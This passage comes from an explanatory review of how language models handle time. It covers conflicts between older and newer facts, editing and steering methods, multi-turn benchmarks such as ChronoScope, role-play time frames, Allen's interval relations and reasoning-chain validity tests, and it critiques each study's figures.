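The percentages fit a sample of 55 revisions, which would mean that GPT-5 switched in the right year for two and in the wrong year for three. The three small models never made a clean switch.

The scoring is harsh, though, because each pattern depends on 54 answers and one stray answer may spoil it. A model that was right 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right only about a third of the time. The answer key is also questionable, because it counts agreement with the old advice as correct in every year before the revision, even years before the old guideline existed. A model that correctly rejected a 2018 recommendation for 2005 would lose its clean pattern. The large "no consistent pattern" row therefore probably overstates the confusion. The rows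 in which a model gives the same answer for 27 years don't have this problem.

Herel, Bartek and colleagues (2024), in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the test in the other direction, from event to date. They put different dates in front of more than 8,000 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, as in "It is 13 April, 2022", and recorded which date made the text most probable. The best model, the base version of Gemma-2 27B, got the year right for 55 per cent of events, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. It got the month right for 42 per cent of those, and the day right for 9 per cent of the events with the correct year and month, so it dated about 2 per cent of all events exactly. The version trained to follow instructions got the year right for 44 per cent. Rewording a headline could also change which date made it most probable.

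These are fairly small models from 2024, and current ones surely do better. But the results suggest that a year is a more reliable cue than a full date, which is a problem for posts that change holders mid-year.

### Why conflicts are hard to detect

A program that could detect conflicts could add a date or correct the answer only where needed. Hossain and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect conflicts from the activations for the undated question. On subjects that were not in its training data, the probe's AUROC was 0.47 to 0.66, close to chance. At their main threshold, it detected between 3 and 23 per cent of the conflicts.

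Elbadry and colleagues' probes did far better, but they are meant to detect changes after the cutoff, such as the one from Ben to Chen, where the model cannot produce the newer name. A conflict requires a newer name that the model can produce, so it can arise from the change from Ana to Ben, which the drift label does not cover.

The question also contains fewer clues to a conflict, because a conflict depends on which of two stored names happens to be stronger in a particular model. Of the 1,287 records that showed a conflict in at least one of the four models, only six did so in all four. If many conflicts are near ties that a small change of wording would reverse, the labels are noisy and no probe could predict them well. There were also few examples of conflict to train on, 123 for the smallest model and 399 for Llama.

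### Changing the memory or changing the question

Retraining can supply a missing fact, but it does not by itself keep the old and new answers separate. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) tested ways of updating models on events from January 2024 to October 2025 and report that several methods based on further training caused models to lose earlier knowledge or mix up periods. One of their examples is the title of the world's richest person, which changed hands six times in that period and belonged to Larry Ellison for a single day. A model that learned only the latest holder could not name the three people who held the title during 2024.

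Knowledge editing is cheaper. It changes a small set of weights so that a subject calls up a new fact, and its usual form overwrites the old one. After an edit from Ben to Chen, the model may name Chen for 2020 as well. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, give a reason. Write k for the activations at the words "the agency" and ΔW for the change in the weights. The effects of the edit on a 2026 question and a 2020 question can then differ by no more than this:

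‖ΔW·k₂₀₂₆ − ΔW·k₂₀₂₀‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k₂₀₂₆ − k₂₀₂₀‖

If the date hardly changes k, the edit has nearly the same effect on both questions. In Llama-3-8B, Huang and colleagues found that the subject's activations under two different dates had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction) in the layers that editing methods usually target. They call this a geometric limit that better optimisation could not overcome.

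That claim is too strong, although the practical difficulty is real. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.97 can still differ by 24 per cent of that length. The claim also seems to conflict with the subject route that Niwa and colleagues found. The two results may be compatible, though, since they saw the largest effect in the middle layers, while Huang and colleagues measured layers 4 to 8 of 32.

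Their own method, PRISM Edit, leaves the choice to later layers. It looks for a single replacement for the subject's activations that produces the old name for an earlier date and the new name for a recent date or no date. On Llama-3, it beat the best existing method by 33.7 points in accuracy on undated questions and by 23.3 points on a score for consistency over time. *Engram Injection* (2026) tries to store each fact with the time it was written. Selecting the right fact worked, but the combined system did not reliably select the right version as well.

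Steering changes a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. Hossain and colleagues averaged the change in activations caused by adding a date to a question, then added a multiple of that average to the activations for the undated question. The next table shows the share of conflicts in which each method put the newer name first. The random column is a control in which the added vector has the same size but an arbitrary direction.

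| Model | Conflicts | Date before the question | Instruction to give the current fact | Steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 101 | 61% | 42% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 248 | 78% | 28% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 481 | 79% | 15% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 596 | 81% | 19% | 38% | 31% |

Steering works clearly better than the random push in the Qwen models, but only slightly better in the other two. The random push still fixes some conflicts, which is another sign that many of them are near ties. When applied to every question in a test on new subjects, steering fixed 36 per cent of Llama's conflicts but also changed the ranking on about 21 per cent of the control questions. At Llama's overall conflict rate, a thousand questions would include some 73 conflicts. Steering would fix about 26 of them and change the ranking on roughly 200 of the questions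 without a conflict. Applying it only where the probe signals a conflict avoids most of these unwanted changes, but then it fixes just 3 to 8 per cent of the conflicts.

Putting a date in front of the question worked best in every model and left 93 to 98 per cent of the control answers unchanged. The success rate is high partly because a record counted as a conflict only if another dated wording had already brought the newer name to the top. But changing "As of 2020, who was" to "In 2020: Who is" brought back the older name in 19 to 39 per cent of cases. "Recovery" here means only that the newer name outranked one competitor. When the base models wrote freely, they often produced no name, and none of the methods reliably made them give the newer one.

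The date also has to be the right one. The researchers chose it knowing when each new holder had taken office. Telling a model to give the current fact, without a date, worked much less well. Giving it today's date in a system prompt may not be enough either. When van Adrichem and colleagues gave a small model the year in this way, for 351 different years, it stated the given year 94.6 per cent of the time, but the verb tenses it preferred implied that year in only 1.7 per cent of cases. Most larger models showed a similar split, although the best of them matched the tense for 53 per cent of the years. These results concern tense, not factual recall, but they are a reason to put the date in the question itself.

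For the agency's merger, that means asking "In 2020, who directed the agency?" instead of "Who directs the agency?" Stating the date requires no detector or access to the model's activations, and it can be done whenever the date is known. It can't supply a name the model never learned, and in a longer conversation the model may again fail to use the date after its first answer.

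## Keeping to one period across several steps

Putting the date in the question works for a single question, but people seldom repeat it when they follow up. Someone who asks "In 2015, who directed the agency?" may then ask "Which ministry did it report to?" and expect an answer for 2015. That year is now the time frame, meaning the period that a conversation or chain of reasoning is about. The time frame applies to later steps until something changes it.

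### How a follow-up question gets its date

Suppose that the agency reported to the Ministry of Health until 2019 and has reported to the Ministry of Science since then. The training text of the model with the mid-2022 cutoff covers both periods. Its reasoning could still go wrong like this:

> Ana directed the agency in 2015; the agency reports to the Ministry of Science; so Ana reported to the science minister.

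The first statement is true of 2015 and the second is true today. The conclusion was never true, because Ana left in 2018, a year before the agency changed ministries. The second step switched to the present without marking the change.

A simple rule gives the query time t of each question in a conversation:

tₖ = the date stated in question k, or tₖ₋₁ if question k states no date

Here t₁ is 2015. The second question states no date, so t₂ is also 2015 and the right answer is the Ministry of Health. If the user had asked "And in 2021?", t₂ would have been 2021 and the right answer would have been the Ministry of Science. A model therefore has to keep the time frame until something changes it. In real conversations, a question can change the time frame without giving a date, as "What did she do next?" does.

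A single question can also take two steps. To answer "Which ministry did the agency report to when Ana became director?", a model has to find the year, 2012, and then look up the ministry for that year. If it finds the year but doesn't use it to look up the ministry, it will answer Science.

### ChronoScope

*Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) tests whether models keep to a time frame, which the paper calls temporal scope. Its benchmark, ChronoScope, contains 1,469,628 chains of questions that a program generated from Wikidata using fixed templates. The first question in a chain sets the time frame. The chains fall into eleven families. The four largest have two questions per chain and make up 85 per cent of the total. The examples below apply their patterns to the agency.

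| Family | Chains | Possible follow-up to "In 2015, who directed the agency?" |
|---|---|---|
| Carryover | 552,408 | Which ministry did it report to? |
| Carryover with "then" | 324,637 | Which ministry did it report to then? |
| Scope switch | 233,098 | What about in 2021? |
| Cross-entity | 144,618 | And who directed its sister agency at the time? |
| Seven other families | 214,867 | Longer series, including counts and questions about whole intervals |

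The researchers tested each model in three settings. With gold history, the model received the earlier questions with their correct answers. With its own history, it received them with its own answers. In the third setting, it received only the current question. The researchers instructed the models to keep to an established period unless the user explicitly changed it, and to reply with just the name or value. The first question didn't count towards the score.

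The present-day rate measures drift to the present. It is the share of questions on which the model gave today's answer, counting only questions whose right answer is different. Each cell below gives the percentages for gold history, own history and question alone, in that order.

| Model | Follow-up questions right | Whole chains right | Present-day answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.1 / 29.4 / 19.2 | 6.1 / 1.5 / 1.2 | 16.3 / 21.5 / 29.2 |
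| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 / 22.5 / 14.1 | 4.5 / 1.3 / 0.8 | 19.7 / 25.4 / 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3 / 18.8 / 11.4 | 3.2 / 0.8 / 0.6 | 22.6 / 28.4 / 34.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.6 / 18.8 / 12.5 | 8.9 / 0.2 / 1.7 | 4.2 / 0.7 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3 / 17.1 / 2.8 | 5.9 / 0.2 / 0.8 | 2.2 / 0.8 / 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.7 / 20.4 / 4.0 | 6.6 / 0.1 / 0.5 | 8.1 / 0.8 / 1.9 |

The present-day rates for the question alone are useful as a baseline. They don't measure a failure to keep to a period, because an undated question gives the model no period to keep to, and today's answer is a sensible reply. GPT-4 gave the present-day answer 29.2 per cent of the time without any history and 16.3 per cent with gold history, so the earlier turns helped it keep to the right period, but not reliably.

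The whole-chain scores understate how well models handle a typical question and follow-up. The first question isn't scored, so a two-question chain has only one scored answer, and GPT-4 got 52 per cent of those right with gold history. If such chains had made up 85 per cent of the test, as they do in the full dataset, its whole-chain score would have been at least 44 per cent. It was 6.1 per cent, so the test sample must have consisted mostly of longer chains, because the researchers sampled separately by family and length.

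### Whether the models knew the right answers

Atri and colleagues conclude that the models have the right knowledge but attach it to the wrong time. A present-day answer doesn't establish this, because a model that answers "the Ministry of Science" may never have learned about the earlier ministry. To distinguish misdated knowledge from missing knowledge, one could repeat the follow-up with its date stated, as Hossain and colleagues did with their questions, and count only the chains in which the model then answers correctly. Atri and colleagues report no such comparison.

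Its results by question family don't support the conclusion either. Qwen-2.5-7B got 40.9 per cent of carryover questions right, where it had to remember the year, but only 2.7 per cent of scope-switch questions, which included the year. The two families differ in other ways, but if losing the year were the main problem, one would expect the model to do worse on carryover questions.

Many of the questions are also obscure. One chain asks what type of thing Jelemek was in 2022 (a cadastral area in the Czech Republic), and another asks where a dentistry professor worked in 2005. A model could easily fail these without any confusion about time. The scoring compares strings of text, so it can reject a correct answer that uses a different name for the same organisation.

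Some of the official answers are wrong or doubtful. They list two politicians as members of the Nazi Party in 2022, apparently because Wikidata gives no end date for their membership and the program treats memberships without one as current. In another chain, the first question is which organisation Jaakko Astola worked for, and the second is "Which organization was it a member of?" Most readers would take "it" to mean the employer, but the expected answer is Academia Europaea, which Astola belonged to. The program also keeps only one value for each subject and relation. A person can belong to several organisations at once, so an answer that counts as drift may also have been true in the earlier year.

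Drift is also not the main kind of error for every model, although the paper claims it is. With gold history, Qwen-2.5-7B got 69 per cent of follow-up questions wrong but gave a present-day answer to only 4.2 per cent of the eligible ones. The rate of present-day answers also fell for the open models when they had to rely on their own earlier answers, although it rose for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

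The larger commercial models drift more, which the paper calls a paradox. This may be partly because a model can drift only to present-day facts it knows. The comparison is also suspect. In a check on 10,000 chains, Qwen-2.5-7B got 25 per cent of questions and 19 per cent of whole chains right, while GPT-4 got 44 per cent of questions but only 6 per cent of whole chains right. These results are very unlikely if both models answered the same chains under the same scoring. Accuracy in the same check hardly changed when GPT-5 reworded the template questions, so their stiff wording probably doesn't explain the errors.

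ChronoScope shows that these models answered fewer follow-up questions correctly when they had to build on their own earlier answers. It is unclear how much of this drop comes from losing track of the time frame and how much from getting an earlier fact wrong.

### Newer models

The nine models in the ChronoScope experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published ChronoScope results for 2026 models. Two other experiments tested related abilities on newer models.

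*Before You Continue* (2026) tested whether assistants apply a time limit mentioned earlier in a conversation. In one scenario, a user has a tooth extraction under sedation at 11:30 and may drink clear fluids until two hours before. At 10:05 the user asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. The assistant should tell the user not to drink at all, but the model Kimi K3 recommended steady sips.

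When asked directly how much time had passed, the thirteen models answered correctly in 92.4 per cent of cases, but they caught only 30.5 per cent of the violations. Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9 per cent, Gemini 3.7 Flash 47.1 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra 30.2 per cent. Claude Opus 5 also gave the most false alarms, at 7 per cent. Unlike ChronoScope, this benchmark uses matched scenarios to check whether the model can work out the elapsed time. When a model calculated it correctly, it still missed the violation in 62.1 per cent of cases. Stating the elapsed time in the system prompt fixed at most about half of the failures.

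These results concern minutes and hours rather than historical periods, and a model may miss a violation because it doesn't volunteer warnings. But the results show that many 2026 models can work out a time correctly and still give advice that ignores it.

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, asked models to answer from the standpoint of an earlier date and counted how often they gave an outcome that became known only later. The rate was 20.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 22.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 42 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It depended heavily on how close the date was to the event:

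| Model | 1 day before the event | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

The scoring counts a correct prediction as a leak, and many outcomes are easy to predict the day before, so the one-day figures are probably too high. Gemini's figure of 40.5 per cent a month ahead is harder to explain as correct prediction.

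The instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better when placed before the question than after it. Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to criticise answers that used later information, which cut its own rate of using such information from 76.8 to 0.8 per cent.

Ding and colleagues required their models to reason as if nothing after the date had happened, which is stricter than keeping to a time frame. A conversation about 2015 doesn't normally rule out later knowledge, and a historian may describe Ana's early years as director in light of how her tenure ended.

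### Naming a moment by a date or by an event

People often set a time frame by naming an event, so the model has to supply the date or work without it.

In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (2025), Kim, Wang and colleagues asked questions such as who was president of the host country during the 1988 Summer Olympics. GPT-4o answered 79.3 per cent correctly, and 92.9 per cent when prompted to reason step by step. It scored 90.4 per cent on a version that added a step by naming the Games only by number ("the 24th Summer Olympics"). Even a 2024 model, then, could keep to one period across several steps when it knew the facts. These scores are far above those on ChronoScope, probably in large part because Olympic hosts and national leaders are well documented.

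In a separate test on current facts, Kim and colleagues also checked the dates that models gave to support their answers. Averaged over eight models, 56.9 per cent of answers were right, but only 35.2 per cent were right and had the right dates. One model named the current king of Sweden correctly but got the start of his reign wrong. The answer is still right despite this mistake, but a next step that depended on when the reign began would be placed in the wrong year.

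A question can identify a moment by its date or by an event, and the answer should be the same either way. Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Temporal Referential Consistency*, tested this with pairs of questions about people's careers. For example, the historian Jaroslav Pelikan joined Concordia Seminary in January 1949. They asked where he worked right before January 1949 and, separately, where he worked right before Concordia Seminary. The correct answer to both is Valparaiso University.

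Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer to both questions in only 33.8 to 42.2 per cent of pairs, depending on the prompt, and the same correct answer in 19.2 to 29.0 per cent. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Under one prompt, the small model Bloomz gave the same answer in 38.8 per cent of pairs but was right in only 0.2 per cent. Training Llama-3.1-8B on worked explanations that connect the event with its date raised its consistency to 42.6 per cent, but it gave the same correct answer in only 13.7 per cent of pairs.

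Gemini did better when the question named the event (36.4 to 40.2 per cent correct) than when it gave the date (25.4 to 36.4 per cent). This makes sense because a model that has learned the order of Pelikan's employers can answer the event question without knowing any dates. To answer the dated question, it also has to know when he changed jobs.

Other experiments suggest that events are harder to work with than dates. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Sun and colleagues replaced the dates in biographies with references to events. Both people and most models then became worse at putting the events in order. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that when the prompt named an event without its year, four models' choice of verb tense showed no clear shift with the event's date. The results probably differ because naming an event helps when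 the answer is next to it in a familiar sequence, as with Pelikan's employers, but not when the model has to work out the event's date.

Models can also be checked for consistency between "before" and "after". If Linkin Park released *Hybrid Theory* just before *Meteora*, it released *Meteora* just after *Hybrid Theory*. In *Temporally Consistent Factuality Probing for Large Language Models*, Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked six older models to complete sentences of both kinds. Average accuracy ranged from 1.0 to 3.6 per cent. GPT-J completed 6.9 per cent of the sentences correctly when the answer was the earlier item, but only 0.4 per cent when it was the later one. The smallest LLaMA model did better on later items.

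The low scores may partly reflect the format, since a base model can continue "released just before" with a date or a tour as easily as with an album. The consistency score compares different wordings in the same direction, so it doesn't detect contradictions between a model's "before" and "after" answers about the order of events.

### Asking the dead about the present

Role-play makes the right time frame harder to identify. If a user asks a model to play Marie Curie, who died in 1934, and then asks who was US president in 2021, the question has an explicit date and an easy answer, but Curie could not have known that answer.

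Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them to name US presidents from before and after each figure's death. They expected a model, by default, to answer questions about the figure's lifetime and decline the rest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 9.6 per cent of the questions about later years, Llama-3.1-8B declined 18.7 per cent, and Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-nano each declined fewer than 3 per cent.

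Llama often both declined to answer a question and answered it in the same reply. Playing Curie, it said it didn't know the 46th president, then said, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden." Claude and Llama refused gradually more often around the character's year of death, with no sharp change at that date. Linear probes on Llama's activations also failed to find a precise boundary there.

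When Bai and colleagues stated the character's year of death and told the models to compare it with the year in the question, refusals to answer questions about later years rose by 75.5 percentage points for Llama and 66.1 for Gemma. But the answers the models did give became less accurate. Llama named every president correctly outside role-play. Its accuracy fell to 92 per cent in ordinary role-play and by another 6.5 points under the stricter instructions.

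In a further test, role-play cut Llama's accuracy on yes/no questions about the release dates of artworks from 85.0 to 38.6 per cent. Bai and colleagues attribute these losses to a shift in how the model represents time. Some of the loss on artworks could also come from characters answering "no" about works released after their death, which the scoring would count as wrong.

Newer models are better at part of this task. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, asked models playing historical characters whether they knew a modern concept, such as a smartphone, and separately asked a question that assumed they did, such as what they do when its battery dies. GPT-4o denied knowing the concept but answered the second question in 65.0 per cent of cases, compared with 6.8 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. The questions were multiple choice and offered "I cannot answer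 that question" as an option, which makes declining easier than in open conversation.

GPT-5.5 did much worse with specific people and characters from outside the role's world. For example, a model playing Shakespeare might be asked who taught Beth Harmon, the heroine of *The Queen's Gambit*, to play chess. GPT-5.5 denied knowing such figures but answered questions about them in 87.8 per cent of cases.

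Whether a model should decline to answer depends on what the user wants. Bai and colleagues leave the question open and also accept a reading in which the character knows about the present and answers as accurately as the model would outside the role. A novelist checking a scene set in 1930 needs a Curie who knows nothing of later events, while a student may want her opinion of modern radiotherapy. A request to "be Marie Curie" doesn't specify which reading is wanted, so the user should say how much the character knows, or the model should ask. Neither reading justifies a reply that denies knowing the answer and then gives it.

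## When the steps of a chain cannot all be true

A model that denies knowing the president's name and then gives it contradicts itself within a sentence or two. Contradictions about time are often harder to notice, because the conflicting steps may be far apart and each may look reasonable on its own.

### What makes a chain inconsistent

Suppose a model summarises the agency's records from the years around the merger:

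> The auditors finished before the merger talks began; the talks ended before the agency froze hiring; the auditors worked during the hiring freeze.

Any two of these statements can be true together. Without the third, the order is audit, talks, freeze. Without the first, the talks came first and the audit fell within a later freeze. Without the second, the freeze could have started before the audit and ended long after it. But all three together require this:

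audit ends < talks start < talks end < freeze starts < audit starts

The audit would have to end before it started.

A chain is chronologically inconsistent if its statements cannot all be true at the times the chain requires. To check this, we can treat each event, tenure or other state as an interval with a start and end date, and each statement as a condition on those dates. The chain is inconsistent if no dates satisfy every condition and also put each interval's start before its end.

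Known dates are conditions too. "Chen was the director when the agency merged" becomes inconsistent only when one adds the dates of the merger and Chen's appointment. A program could find the contradiction about the audit from the text alone, but it would also need those dates to find the one about Chen.

A chain can be consistent and still be false. For example, suppose Dana never directed the agency. The step "Dana directed the agency during the merger" is then false, but it is consistent with any chain that doesn't mention the real director.

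### Allen's thirteen relations

In 1983, the computer scientist James Allen published a way to reason about intervals whose dates are unknown. It uses 13 relations between intervals. The table lists seven of them, and the other six are the converses in its third column, which describe the same situations with the two intervals named in reverse order.

| Relation | Meaning | Converse | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
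| X before Y | X ends, and Y starts later | after | Ana's tenure is before Chen's |
| X meets Y | Y starts at the moment X ends | met by | Ana's tenure meets Ben's |
| X overlaps Y | X starts first, Y starts before X ends, and X ends first | overlapped by | The agency's years under the Ministry of Health overlap Ben's tenure |
| X starts Y | Both start together and X ends first | started by | Ben's first year in office starts his tenure |
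| X during Y | X starts later than Y and ends earlier | contains | The year of the merger is during Ben's tenure |
| X finishes Y | Both end together and X starts later | finished by | Ben's last year in office finishes his tenure |
| X equals Y | Both start together and end together | equals | The years 2012 to 2017 equal Ana's tenure |

Exactly one of the 13 relations holds between any two intervals. Comparing each endpoint of X with each endpoint of Y takes four comparisons, and each can come out as earlier, equal or later. That makes 81 patterns, but only 13 are possible when each interval starts before it ends.

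Composition combines two relations. Given how X relates to Y and how Y relates to Z, it lists the possible relations between X and Z:

before ∘ before = {before}

overlaps ∘ overlaps = {before, meets, overlaps}

before ∘ after = {all 13 relations}

The third line gives no information, because if the audit came before the talks and the talks came after the freeze, the audit and the freeze could be related in time in any way. Of the 169 possible combinations of two relations, 97 leave exactly one possible relation between the first event and the last.

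A program can use composition to look for contradictions. It takes three intervals at a time, works out which relations between the first and the third are possible given how each relates to the second, and removes any that conflict with the relation in the chain. It repeats this for all sets of three until nothing changes. If every pair still has at least one possible relation, the chain is path-consistent. In the audit example, composition allows only "before" between the audit and the freeze, but the relation in the chain is "during", so no relation remains and the chain fails the check.

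Path consistency can miss contradictions when statements allow several relations, as in "the audit took place before or during the freeze". Deciding whether such statements can all be true is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is easy if the chain states one exact relation for each pair of events, because a program can translate the relations into constraints on the order of starts and ends, then look for a loop like the one in the audit example.

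People make these mistakes too. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* presents 360 stories written for the study and records the relation between every two events in each story. In 32 stories, the recorded relations cannot all be true. All 640 inconsistent sets of three relations have the same form: A meets B, B meets C, and A meets C. Any two of these relations are compatible, but all three together require B to start and end at the same moment. The annotators apparently assumed that if A meets B and B meets C, then A meets C, an inference that is valid for "before" but not for "meets".

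### Known dates in the wrong order

A model may build an impossible timeline because it doesn't know the dates. To rule this out, in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) first asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each event in a large collection and discarded the events it got wrong. They kept 100 events, one for each year of the twentieth century. Then they shuffled lists of these events, 20 of each length, and asked the model to put each list in chronological order.

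Rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 when they match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The last column is calculated from a second correlation measure, Kendall's τ, which compares the events two at a time.

| Events in list | Lists exactly right | Rank correlation | Average number of pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 of 1 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.94 | 0.6 of 10 |
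| 10 | 10% | 0.96 | 2.7 of 45 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.96 | 12 of 190 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.93 | 116 of 1,225 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.79 | 840 of 4,950 |

A model can put most pairs of events in the right order and still get the whole list wrong, because a list contains many pairs. GPT-4.1 ordered about 94 per cent of pairs correctly for both five and ten events. If each pair had an independent 94 per cent chance of being right, all ten pairs in a five-event list would be right 54 per cent of the time, and all 45 pairs in a ten-event list only 6 per cent of the time. The measured rates of fully correct lists, 45 and 10 per cent, are close to this, although errors aren't independent, because one misplaced event can reverse several pairs. Each length was tested on 20 lists, so the true rate for five events could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds.

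A high rank correlation therefore does not guarantee that a chain of inferences is reliable. The chain may depend on the order of one pair of events, such as Chen's appointment and the merger, and reversing that pair is enough to make the conclusion impossible.

Spacing the events further apart helped only a little. When most of the events were at least 50 years apart, GPT-4.1 got 55 per cent of five-event lists and 20 per cent of ten-event lists exactly right.

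The date check shows that the model could recall each year when asked about one event at a time. To sort the events, it had to recall and compare all the years at once, and it returned the list in a fixed format without first working through the dates. The errors may therefore come from failing to use known dates together rather than from a poor grasp of what "earlier" means.

GPT-4.1 did better when Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked it directly whether something was possible. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time about whether a US president could have used a given technology in office. They also asked whether several presidents had all been alive at the same time, which is true if:

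latest birth ≤ earliest death

In batches with equal numbers of true and false cases, GPT-4.1 correctly classified 95 per cent of pairs, 91 per cent of groups of three and 85 per cent of groups of four.

GPT-4.1 gave a self-contradictory answer when asked whether Rutherford B. Hayes and Dwight D. Eisenhower could have exchanged a letter. It first answered that they couldn't have met, but then gave 1890 to 1893 as the years when their lives overlapped and concluded that a meeting was chronologically possible but implausible.

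### Right answers with invalid steps

Either a model's reasoning or its final answer can be wrong while the other is right. Here are the four combinations for the question "Who directed the agency when it merged?"

| Steps | Answer | Chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency merged in 2020; Ben was director from 2018 to 2023 | Ben | valid | right |
| The agency merged in 2020; Ben took over from Ana in 2021 | Ben | invalid | right |
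| The agency merged in 2020; Ben was director from 2018 to 2023 | Chen | valid | wrong |
| The agency merged in 2020; Chen took over from Ben in 2019 | Chen | invalid | wrong |

In the second row, the steps imply that Ana was the director at the time of the merger, which contradicts the answer. A test that scores only the answer would give this row full marks.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, counted all four combinations with a tool called TRACE. It generates puzzles from Allen's relations, such as "A after C, B during C. Is A after B?" (The answer is yes.) The model must write its steps as a list of relations and then answer yes or no. A program checks each step against what the given facts imply.

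TRACE controls the difficulty D of a puzzle with a formula:

D = n^1.75 × w

Here n is the number of events and w is the average weight of the relations in the given facts. The weights run from 0.8 for "equals" to 2.0 for "overlaps" and "during". Zhou and colleagues chose them by judging how hard each relation is to handle. Three events linked by two facts have a difficulty of about 10. The hardest puzzles have 16 events and about 60 facts, for a difficulty of 185.

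Zhou and colleagues gave 1,200 questions, 200 at each of six levels, to eight reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The first four in the table are smaller open models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The percentages are averages over the six levels, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Right answer, valid chain | Right answer, invalid chain | Invalid chains as a share of right answers |
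|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.4% | 17.8% | 50% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.1% | 23.8% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41.1% | 28.0% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4% | 26.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.8% | 19.9% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8% | 12.2% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.5% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 13.9% | 14% |

The paper highlights the 28 per cent rate of "spurious guessing" for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. That figure is a share of all questions, and the same cases make up 41 per cent of the model's right answers.

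All eight models gave right answers with valid chains less often as the puzzles became harder. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the written steps got worse. It answered 97.5 per cent of the hardest questions correctly, slightly above its 96.9 per cent average across all levels.

DeepSeek-R1's results fell sharply at the hardest level, mainly because Zhou and colleagues capped each output at 8,192 tokens. Of the model's 200 outputs at this level, 74 reached the cap, and 125 of the other 126 were correct. The questions it finished may have been easier than the rest, but there is little sign that its logic failed. The smaller models failed differently, often repeating the same step until they reached the cap.

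The count of invalid chains is also uncertain, because the program passes a step only if it matches exactly what all the facts together imply. Suppose the facts state that A overlaps B and B overlaps C. A model can correctly infer that A is before, meets or overlaps C. If the remaining facts narrow this to "before", the program marks the step as invalid, even though it is true and follows from the two facts.

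The checker can also reject sensible notation. GPT-5-mini once wrote that the start of C was less than the start of G, which is a normal way to compare intervals. Zhou and colleagues classed this as a hallucination because their instructions allowed only Allen's 13 relations between whole events. The models also worked through the puzzle in a separate text before writing the list of steps, so the steps checked were not their full reasoning.

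Other features of the test may make the models look better than they are. The program doesn't check whether a step follows from earlier ones, so a model could copy out the given facts, guess, and still get credit for a valid chain. The guess may also be likely to be right, because for every pair of events, the pool of possible questions contains one whose answer is yes and twelve whose answer is no. If Zhou and colleagues drew evenly from this pool, a model that always answered no would be right 92 per cent of the time. They don't report the proportion of yes and no answers in their sample.

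TRACE gives good evidence that smaller reasoning models often write faulty steps before a correct answer, but it doesn't show how many of those answers were guesses.

### Right dates, wrong inference

In an earlier test, a model gave the right dates and still drew an impossible conclusion. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning*, asked whether the television series *Ben 10* aired between the first and the third year after 2000. Claude 3.5 answered yes. It correctly said the series ran from December 2005 to April 2008, then added that this "clearly falls within the specified period from 2001 to 2003".

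Their tool, Drowzee, takes dated facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata and generates questions whose answers a program can calculate. For a series that ran from 2005 to 2008, some part of the run falls one to three years after year t if:

2005 − 3 ≤ t ≤ 2008 − 1

The answer is therefore yes for any t from 2002 to 2007, and no for 2000.

Li and colleagues put 1,800 such questions to nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The models gave faulty responses to between 16.7 and 39.2 per cent of them, compared with 24.7 to 59.8 per cent of Drowzee's 7,200 questions without a temporal element. Some errors may also come from the wording. Drowzee builds its questions from logical operators and puts the operators' names into English sentences, so it may ask whether an event "globally" happened within a period. The operators "finally", "globally" and "until" produced the most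 errors.

Li and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause. In the questions without a temporal element, wrong inference accounted for about half of the errors and wrong knowledge for 42 per cent. They report that wrong inference was also the more common cause in the temporal questions. But GPT-4 did the sorting, and when they checked 100 cases by hand, it was right in only about 71. The sorting is therefore too unreliable to establish the proportions, although the *Ben 10* example shows that errors of inference occur.

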